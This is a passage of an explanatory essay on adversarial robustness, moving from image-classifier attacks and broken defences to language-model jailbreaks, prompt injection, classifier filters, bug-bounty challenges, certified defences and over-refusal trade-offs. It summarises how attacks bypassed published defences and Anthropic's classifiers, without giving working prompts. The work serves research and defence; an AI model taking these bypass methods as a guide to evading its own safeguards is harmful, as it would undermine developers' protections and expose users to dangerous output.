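These non-robust features help a classifier in the same way that grass helps it find cows, but people can't see them. If the theory is right, adversarial training stops a network from using some useful information, which may be part of why Mądry's defended network did worse on ordinary pictures.

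The experiment shows that some adversarial examples depend on useful patterns, but not that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite a researcher who built attacks that did not use these patterns, and those attacks did not transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular set of weights.

Researchers also disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of a dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) casts doubt on whether they are useful in general. If they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone.

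Near-linearity has lost some support as an explanation for adversarial examples in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks respond between an ordinary picture and its altered version. Under Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, the response should be close to a straight line, but it bent more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Many small changes still add up to a large one in linear classifiers, and the one-step attack still works on deep networks, but near-linearity cannot fully explain their vulnerability. The cause is still under study. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a theoretical paper from February 2026, argues that most convolutional networks, the standard type for images, are vulnerable to small changes.

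### Defences that failed

Researchers proposed many defences that needed less computation than adversarial training and seemed to work better. Judging a defence requires a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. Researchers usually assumed a "white-box" attacker, who has the network's weights, knows how the defence works, and may make any change within a norm ball.

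*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine papers at a major conference, ICLR 2018, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their defences made the gradient useless to an attacker by adding random steps, steps with no gradient, or very long chains of computation. The network's errors remained, but the standard attacks could no longer find them.

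The three researchers found ways round each obstacle. Some defences "cleaned" a picture, changing it only slightly, before classifying it. The researchers ran this cleaning step as normal but ignored it when they calculated the gradient. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Tested on their own, four fell to 0% accuracy, two to 5% and 9%, and the last to 55%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

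Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that authors could check for. For example, an attack with many steps should beat an attack with one, and an attack that can change the image without limit should always succeed. If it doesn't, the attack is failing for a reason other than the network's robustness.

The advice changed how researchers tested their defences, but it didn't make the defences sound. An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them. One of these defences, published in 2020, deliberately masked its gradients, even though researchers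 had been warned about this two years earlier.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. The researchers who proposed the defences had often reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without fitting it to their own. Several of the defences added a new idea to adversarial training and were less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random, but they reported every defence they had selected. The researchers behind twelve of the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those behind the thirteenth did not reply.

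Their main conclusion was that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. But AutoAttack, released in 2020, does provide an automated minimum standard by running four attacks that need no tuning. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, reports that AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defences and found lower accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by over ten percentage points.

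Later defences failed in the same ways as earlier ones. Talluri describes a group of defences that used image-generating models to remove an attacker's changes. Their robustness collapsed once other researchers calculated the gradients correctly. Talluri also reports a 2025 benchmark in which an AI agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' real code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so checking defences may soon be automated.

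A defence that passes these tests still protects only against the changes in its threat model. One benchmark that Talluri reviews tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick whichever attack worked best, the models did worse than random guessing.

### Nine thousand papers later

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote both studies of broken defences, later presented this history to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale. His talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, included a recorded demonstration on a defence published that year at a top computer security conference. The defended classifier got 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right. When Carlini ran the paper's own attack, accuracy on the pictures he tested rose to 100%, although an attack is meant to lower it.

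An attack that improves a classifier is a clear warning sign. The code was following the gradient in the direction that should have increased the loss, so Carlini changed one character to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%. He was worried that reviewers had missed the error even though researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about any other problem of this kind.

He acknowledged that anyone can find a bad paper, so he looked at the best results. By 2020, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had been rising steadily, and if the trend had continued, it would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk. Instead, progress levelled off over the next four years. By his count, researchers had written more than nine thousand papers on the problem in ten years. He said they might have made the problem too hard by giving the attacker complete access to the model.

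The results have barely moved since. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, still has a 2024 network in first place for changes of up to 8/255. The network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was trained on 300 million artificial pictures in addition to the real ones. It gets 93.68% of ordinary pictures right and 73.71% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. The runner-up adds a component to the same network and scored 75.28% on the standard test, but an attack tailored to that component cut its score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

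This is an improvement on the 45.8% of 2017, and robust networks now lose only a little accuracy on unaltered pictures. But an attacker can still make the best network misclassify about one picture in four, using changes that don't affect what a person sees in the picture.

Some of the recent standstill may come from lack of interest. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 defended models in this category of the leaderboard in July, all published between 2018 and 2024. But the slowdown Carlini described began earlier, while people were still submitting entries. Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, also said in *When Images Fool AI Models*, in Communications of the ACM, that there had been no significant breakthrough in five years. Rando, Carlini and colleagues call even this "toy" problem largely unsolved.

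Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose goals that do not require solving the adversarial example problem, because otherwise they were "going to lose". He did not want them to spend the next ten years on it, and he expected defences for language models to be even harder to check than those for image models. A goal such as "this model will never explain how to build a bomb, whatever anyone types" requires developers to rule out every input that could fool the model, which is the same problem with more ways to attack. Carlini still thought it useful to imagine an attacker even when no one is attacking, because if a determined adversary cannot make a model misbehave, chance is unlikely to do so either.

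## Did the lessons about testing defences carry over to language models?

By 2020, researchers working on image classifiers broadly agreed that nobody should trust a defence until someone who knows how it works has tried hard to break it. Language-model researchers accepted this standard in principle, and some had helped to establish it, but many still tested their defences with methods that had already misled image researchers.

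Most of these defences address one of two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user uses an input that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads make it act against its user's intent. For example, hidden text in an email might make an agent delete its user's files.

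### What a list of old attacks measures

The easiest way to test a defence is to try attacks that worked on earlier models and report the share that succeed. Like the error rate on a held-out test set, this figure relies on the assumption that future inputs will resemble those tested. That is often roughly true of ordinary users, but attackers look for inputs that the developers did not think of.

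Even if the assumption held, a low success rate would offer little protection against a persistent attacker. Suppose that a defence stops 99% of the attacks on a list, and that each new attempt also has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than this.

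The 1% figure is also unreliable. Attacks usually get onto public lists because they worked against older models, and developers often build defences using the same attacks or similar ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that in most of machine learning, a system that has overfitted to familiar cases can still be partly useful. An overfitted defence is less useful, because attackers can switch to unfamiliar attacks. In the researchers' experience, defences that stopped nearly every attack on public lists were often among the easiest to break.

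Some researchers test with an attack algorithm instead of a list, but they often run one from an earlier paper unchanged and with little computing power. Tramèr and colleagues found that the image defences they broke in 2020 had often been tested in much the same way.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, tested 12 published defences for language models in October 2025. Some add instructions that restate the user's task, and others train the model on known attacks. A third group uses a separate model to filter its inputs or outputs. The rest rely on a check that is meant to be hidden from the attacker.

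The researchers who proposed these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work, adapted it to the defence, and gave it plenty of computing power. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. One defence against prompt injection had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but let through 96% of the adapted ones. One filter did better than most but still failed 71% of the time.

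They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, they compared the participants with an automated search. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants together succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the people, since it sets the best of several hundred against a single program. But it is also realistic, because a company that releases a model faces all of its attackers at once.

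The percentages come from different tests, so readers cannot use them to rank the defences. They also do not show how likely an ordinary user would be to succeed, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, since they stop careless attackers with few resources. The results do undermine the original near-zero figures, which readers could easily have taken as evidence of security.

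Nasr and colleagues blame some of this on image research itself. Researchers who turned to language models approached the problem "as if it were a (vision) adversarial example problem". With images, a short program can find a damaging change far more reliably than a person can, so testing a defence well meant writing and running the right code. This is unusual in computer security, where people find most new attacks and software only helps them. Researchers built similar programs for text, which has no norm ball to search within, but these were slow, needed a lot of compute and often did worse than a skilled person. Without a dependable automated attack that needed little compute, many researchers went back to using lists of attacks.

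The image field had therefore passed on a sound rule, that defences should be tested against an attacker who adapts, and an assumption that the attacker could be a program. Nasr and colleagues go further and call adaptive testing of language-model defences "strictly worse" than image testing was a decade earlier. This comparison seems too generous to the image field, where almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017.

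### Adversarial training with human attackers

Adversarial training was one of the few image defences to survive careful testing, so it was natural to try it on language. But finding attacks to train on was harder. Mądry and colleagues could calculate a new attack on each picture in seven steps, while nobody had an equally reliable calculation for text.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, used people to find the failures instead. In 2022 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues built a system in which one language model continued short passages of fiction and a classifier was meant to reject any continuation where someone got hurt. The injuries stood in for a catastrophe, and the team wanted a filter so reliable that, as far as anyone could tell, it would never let an injury through. Contractors wrote passages in which the classifier missed an injury, the team trained the classifier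 on those passages, and the contractors then looked for more.

The training increased the average time contractors needed to find a new failure from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 when they had a software tool to help them. Accuracy on ordinary passages did not fall, although it usually does when image classifiers are trained this way. But contractors could still defeat the filter in less than an hour on average, so it was very far from never failing.

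The team later wrote that the project had fallen well short of its target and that their first announcement had been too positive for such weak results. Failures still occurred in randomly chosen passages, with no attacker involved, and adversarial training had not made these failures rarer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the safety non-profit FAR.AI, cites the project as evidence that language models remain exploitable even after a lot of adversarial training.

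Developers now do something similar on a larger scale through red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem before someone exploits it. Training the model on the attacks they find is a slow form of adversarial training. Some developers speed it up by having another language model write the attacks. Others alter the model's internal activations during training instead of the words it reads. Activations are continuous, like the pixel values in an image, so developers can use gradients to adjust them.

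Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, three of which involved training on attacks. Two of those three failed in every case tested and the third in 96%. They see the same pattern as with images, where adversarial training gave real robustness only when the training program kept making new attacks against the latest version of the network. Human red teams are too slow to do this, since a contractor who needs 26 minutes to find one failure will find fewer than twenty in an eight-hour day.

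### Filters around the model

The best evidence of progress comes from developers who stopped relying on the model's own refusals. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, are separate language models that monitor a conversation and stop it if it becomes dangerous. When Anthropic announced them, it did not promise complete robustness and wrote that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in use, although adversarial attacks had been public for more than ten years.

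The system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) aims to prevent universal jailbreaks rather than every jailbreak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that works on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous subject and produces detailed answers. They reasoned that someone without expertise would need correct help with many steps to make a chemical weapon, so an attack that works on one question may do little harm. This fits Carlini's advice to choose goals that don't depend on solving the whole adversarial example problem.

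To build the classifiers, the developers write a "constitution", in this case a list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model uses it to produce thousands of example conversations, and software then translates, rewords and disguises them to add variety. One classifier checks what the user writes, and another scores the answer token by token so that it can stop it partway through.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 outsiders to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The researchers told them how the system worked and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports showed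 a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions.

That prototype would also have refused about 44% of the messages people send to Claude, too many for a usable product. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, refused just 0.38 percentage points more traffic than an unprotected model and added 23.7% to running costs. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But that test was automated and used prepared attacks, whereas people had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype. Sharma and colleagues give both sets of results in their abstract, and a reader could easily think they describe one system.

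The defences first failed completely in a public challenge in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and four teams passed all eight levels. One team used a universal jailbreak, and another used a nearly universal one.

Anthropic then redesigned the system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a question and its answer can each look harmless alone, so the new classifiers read them together. To save money, the latest version first runs a very simple check on numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. Only the traffic that looks suspicious, about 5.5%, goes to a larger classifier. In their tests, the researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in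 at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Latest version | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

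The cost clearly fell by a large amount, but the gain in security is harder to judge because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities, compared with about 19 expected at the earlier rate. These results are good evidence that reading questions and answers together helps, but weak evidence that the latest version is more secure than the two before it. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

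Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the latest version and found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. The two-stage version had passed the same test, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, by the British government body UK AISI, reports that an automated attack also succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. UK AISI had broken every model it had tested, although some now took more time and skill.

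Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of these jailbreaks, its score fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Attacks on image classifiers don't have this drawback, because the attacker only wants a wrong label.

### A bypass with political consequences

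In June 2026 a dispute over one jailbreak took two of Anthropic's models off the market for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with filters against dangerous cybersecurity work. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported. Amazon researchers still found a way past the filters, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials, according to PBS. On 12 June the government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

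The bypass seems to have been minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model had identified some software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but there was some outside support from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen a copy of Amazon's findings. She described the prompts as designed for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

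Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. The 99% figure has the same weakness as a score on a list of old attacks, because it measures protection against one technique the developer already knew about. Anthropic does not present it as general protection and writes that full robustness to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

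Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, and how easy it is to find and use. Image researchers didn't need such a scale because they could count wrong labels. A severity scale is a better guide to real harm, but it makes a developer's claims harder to check, because deciding whether an answer would help a skilled hacker takes expertise and leaves room for disagreement.

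### Does robustness come with capability?

Many safety researchers hoped that adversarial examples would stop being a problem as AI systems became more capable, reasoning that if they were the mistakes of a crude system, a better one should make fewer of them. FAR.AI argued against relying on this in its 2023 essay, using evidence mainly from the board game Go.

KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo by steering them into positions that KataGo badly misjudged. Human amateurs could easily beat the second program. The same approach worked on two other leading programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

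Go programs should have been easier to defend than image classifiers, because they are built to beat opponents, which the designers of an image classifier may never consider. KataGo also searches through possible future moves instead of relying only on its network's initial evaluation. More search made it harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move, far more than it needs for superhuman play. Researchers at FAR.AI later tried several defences, including repeated rounds of adversarial training. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained opponent.

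These results show that a system can be superhuman on average and still fail badly against an opponent built to beat it, but not that every capable system must have such weaknesses. Go programs are narrow, and KataGo was already known to struggle with positions that require careful counting. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also acknowledges that capability often helps, since pre-training image classifiers on more data makes them more robust. It puts the chance that someone solves the problem before AI transforms society at 20% and the chance that nobody ever does at 35%, and describes both figures as subjective.

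FAR.AI worried more about one AI system exploiting another than about outsiders doing so. Many alignment plans use a helper model, such as a reward model, to train or check the main one. The essay favours methods that would still work if the helper had weaknesses.

Studies of language models partly support the hope. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that the larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms. Nikolaus Howe and colleagues at FAR.AI compared language models across a thousandfold range of sizes. Size alone did not reliably make a model more robust, but larger models gained more from adversarial training and were better at resisting attacks they had not trained on. More computing power also helped the attackers, however, and when both sides used more, the attackers' advantage grew.

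## Which parts of the image attack problem misled language-model researchers?

Image researchers made the attack problem manageable by assuming that an attacker makes a small change to a particular picture, that gradients will find the most damaging change, and that each picture has one correct label. These assumptions made results easy to measure, but they hold poorly for text. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may produce little progress.

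### A change nobody notices

A change too small to see doesn't alter a picture's correct label, but readers can see any change to a sentence. Morris, Lifland and colleagues wrote in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) that an indistinguishable change "lacks a clear analog in text".

Many early attacks on text tried to preserve meaning instead of appearance. They targeted programs that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, and replaced words with others meant to be synonyms until the program's output changed. Changing "film" to "films" was enough to make one classifier classify a negative review as positive. But many replacements were not synonyms, as when one attack turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

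Morris and colleagues asked people whether the altered reviews from two leading attacks kept their meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, and the researchers thought a valid attack should score at least 4. When they tightened one attack's limits to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Much of the weakness that earlier researchers had measured therefore came from changes that broke their own rule against altering the meaning. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), Chiang found the same fault in four widely used word-substitution methods.

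The rule that an attacker's changes must be too small to notice makes little sense for jailbreaks, because a user who wants forbidden instructions has nobody to hide the changes from. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out that many automated attacks on chatbots work even though people can easily spot them. Defences that rely on the change being small don't apply to these attacks. Concealment can still matter in prompt injection, where an attacker may need to keep the user from noticing the planted instructions.

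### The norm ball as a yardstick

The norm ball, the set of images within a fixed distance of the original, gave image researchers a common problem to work on. If everyone allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, they could compare defences by a single number. A classifier that failed inside the ball was clearly insecure, though one that stayed accurate there was not necessarily secure.

Image researchers had to limit how much an attacker could change a picture, because a classifier that answers "dog" after the attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is correct. But a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb has failed whatever the user typed, so there is no original input for the attacker to stay close to. Rando and colleagues add that an attacker who has a language model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Nobody would count retraining as an attack on an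 image classifier, since anyone can train a classifier to perform badly.

If researchers allow every possible input, they also allow a user to paste in a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it, which produces harmful text but gives the user nothing new. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

Language-model researchers also cannot readily rely on one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed, an attack that fails even with no limit on its changes. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit. A low success rate can therefore mean either a good defence or a weak attack.

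### Gradient search, with pictures and with words

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said there was "basically exactly one way" to attack an image classifier, which was gradient descent. It works on images because pixel values can be changed by tiny amounts, whereas words have no intermediate values between them. A gradient can suggest which replacement word might help, but it is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large one. An attacker also can't try every sequence, because with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 20.

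Vision-language models accept both images and text, so researchers can directly compare attacks on the two. The image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers like those the language model uses to represent tokens. A slight change to a pixel shifts these numbers slightly, so an attacker can follow gradients from the model's answer back to the picture.

Carlini also worked on *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023), which tested attacks through both text and images. The researchers first used two existing text attacks on Vicuna, a chatbot whose training discouraged toxic language. Although the attacks could choose 30 tokens, the better one made Vicuna produce the chosen toxic words in at most 8% of cases. The researchers then used images to attack three open vision-language systems, two of which used Vicuna as their language model, and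 succeeded every time within 500 steps.

The text result could have meant that Vicuna was robust to text, or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tests that they knew had solutions. They used GPT-2, an older and smaller model, because the work required a lot of computing. They tried up to a million short sequences of tokens in front of ordinary passages until one made the model produce a very unlikely next word. They then tested whether the two attacks could find any sequence with the same effect.

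| Attack | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| Better text attack | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| Weaker text attack | 3.1% | 9.5% |

If an attack misses nearly nine out of ten known solutions, its failure to find one is very weak evidence that a model is safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better attack would break text-only models too. The success of attacks using images supported this but did not prove it, because an image can produce internal numbers that no sequence of words would.

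The conjecture soon proved correct. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) credits Andy Zou and colleagues with an efficient text attack published later the same year. According to Kumar and colleagues, the attack succeeded up to 84% of the time, even on models such as GPT-3.5 whose weights the attackers could not see.

Text attacks still did not become as reliable as image attacks. Rando and colleagues describe automated search over text as close to random search, and such a weak attack can make a defence look better than it is. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that a filter for statistically unusual text made an automated attack less effective, and that adapting the attack to evade the filter was difficult because searching over text takes so much computation. But the filter isn't suited to catching fluent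 requests written by people, because that text isn't unusual.

### Image attacks that did not transfer

Attacks on one image classifier often work on another, so researchers had reason to fear that an image built to jailbreak an open vision-language model would also jailbreak commercial ones. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for such transfer among more than 40 open models, 18 of which they had made.

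A picture built to jailbreak one model always succeeded, and it worked for many different harmful requests. It had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. A picture built against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no others.

Schaeffer and colleagues did get some transfer between near-copies. In one test, the other models started from the same weights as the attacked model and trained on the same data plus some more. The attack raised their score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model. An attack on eight near-copies together worked almost as well on a ninth, unless the ninth had gone through an extra stage of training.

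An attacker who had the model's weights could therefore attack it easily through images, but one without them would find this much harder than the older research suggested. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that transferable attacks were impossible, and they tested only attacks that used gradients. Attackers can also put ordinary words in an image. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed in *CHAI* that readable signs can misdirect vision-language models that steer drones and vehicles.

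### One correct label

A chatbot's answer has no correct label to compare it with, so someone has to judge whether it is harmful. There are too many answers for people to read, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge them. Rando and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong. Some judges count anything other than a refusal as harmful, and an attack may fool the judge as well as the model. If a defence uses the same judge as its filter, it gets a perfect score by definition.

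*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human ratings of 6,642 answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced sample, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Earlier studies had found that judges agreed well with people, but had not accounted for the strange text that attacks can produce or for differences between models.

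The sample makes the judges look worse than they would in general use. To save labour, the researchers showed people only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. But researchers count flagged answers as successful attacks, and people rated 5,205 of these 6,642 flagged answers harmless. These errors especially favour attacks that make many attempts. One of the five attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand would report about ten false successes. In one comparison this attack looked strongest, but it came last after the researchers corrected for the judge's mistakes.

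Some researchers think the goal is simpler for language models than for image classifiers. A classifier should output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for a picture of a cat, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can split a dangerous request into questions that each look harmless. Although the rule is easy to state, nobody has a reliable way to check whether a model follows it.

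### What text certificates guarantee

Kumar and colleagues produced a certificate for text with a method called erase-and-check. A safety filter reads a request, then reads it again with the last token removed, then with the last two removed, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system refuses. Suppose that an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request P. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so

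if the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags P + α for every α of at most d tokens,

where α is the added text. The guarantee covers every possible addition of that length, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet. The language model Llama 2, used as the filter, flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests, so the certificate covered 92% of them.

The proof is much simpler than the one for images because it only has to guarantee that harmful requests aren't mistaken for harmless ones. Few people would disguise a harmless request as a harmful one just to have it refused. But checking is slow when the attacker can put tokens anywhere. A small, fast filter took 28 seconds per request to cover six scattered tokens, compared with 0.01 seconds to read the request once.

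The certificate also holds only if the harmful request remains, word for word, once the added text is erased. An attacker who rewrites the whole request leaves no added text to erase. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, on six open models. On average, 13.33% succeeded with no defence and 13.16% with erase-and-check, however much text it erased. Results differed widely between models, and four of the six refused every request without any defence. The theorem remains true, but Pratap and colleagues describe it as "silent" about attacks that rewrite the request.

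SmoothLLM is closer to the image method of Cohen and colleagues. It makes several copies of a request, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because attacks lose their effect gradually, and offers a probabilistic guarantee instead. Changing random characters also does little to a fluent request. In Pratap and colleagues' tests, the average attack success rate with SmoothLLM was 15.17%, slightly higher than with no defence.

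A more recent approach, presented in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), sets an upper limit on the share of attacks that a filter will miss. The limit is guaranteed only if future attacks come from the same distribution as the examples used to set it, which is also the assumption behind the held-out test set. The guarantee can fail if the mix of attacks changes, and it does not cover attackers who adapt. An image certificate, by contrast, holds against an attacker who knows everything about the defence, but only for tiny changes to the image.

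### Is over-refusal the price of robustness?

Adversarial training made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless. A classifier that answers "frog" to every picture is just as hard to fool, but its flaw is obvious because it gets only 10% on CIFAR-10. A chatbot's score on harmful requests doesn't reveal over-refusal, so researchers have to measure usefulness separately, and they have no single agreed test for it.

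With erase-and-check, every extra version of a request that the filter reads is another chance for a false alarm, so a wider guarantee tends to mean more refusals of safe requests. When the added text could only come at the end, Llama 2 still passed 97% of safe requests with up to 20 tokens erased. When the text could be anywhere, its accuracy fell faster, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens. A smaller filter trained on shortened requests stayed above 98% even at 30 tokens.

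Over-refusal therefore resembles the image trade-off in its effect, but probably has a different cause. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a robust image classifier stops using patterns that help it recognise things. A stricter text filter misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and a better filter can reduce both, as Anthropic's redesign seems to have done.

### Should researchers go back to simpler problems?

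Schwinn and colleagues want to restore some of what image research had, including shared leaderboards and open models that don't change between tests. They suggest starting with narrow failures that are easy to detect, such as using slurs. They also propose training a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists and could check the result without a judge, much as in Carlini and colleagues' brute-force tests. Rando and colleagues also favour well-defined problems for scientific work, although they see value in showing that a real system can cause harm that is hard to measure exactly.

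Researchers risk spending years, once again, on a problem that attackers can ignore. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that image defences which did well inside the norm ball could fail after a simple change of colour, and that people have found easy attacks on leading chatbots that automated methods had missed. The proposed tests are therefore better suited to improving attack algorithms than to deciding whether a chatbot is safe to release.

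In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues also doubted that outsiders would break language-model defences in large numbers, as they had with image defences, because the work requires far more resources. By October, Nasr and colleagues had broken twelve language-model defences.

Text gives defenders some advantages. An image classifier outputs only a label, but a chatbot produces text that a filter can read. Schwinn and colleagues see this as an opportunity that image researchers never had. When asked whether text might be easier to defend, Carlini pointed out that an image classifier takes in about a million continuous values, while a text might have a thousand words, each from a fixed list of tokens. He granted that this "might make things a lot easier". But he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model.

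## What did medical image models that learned the wrong cue show?

A classifier can fail badly without an attacker, and some of the best-documented cases come from medicine. Researchers trained networks to find disease in scans and got excellent test scores, but then discovered that the networks were partly recognising something other than disease.

### High scores can mislead

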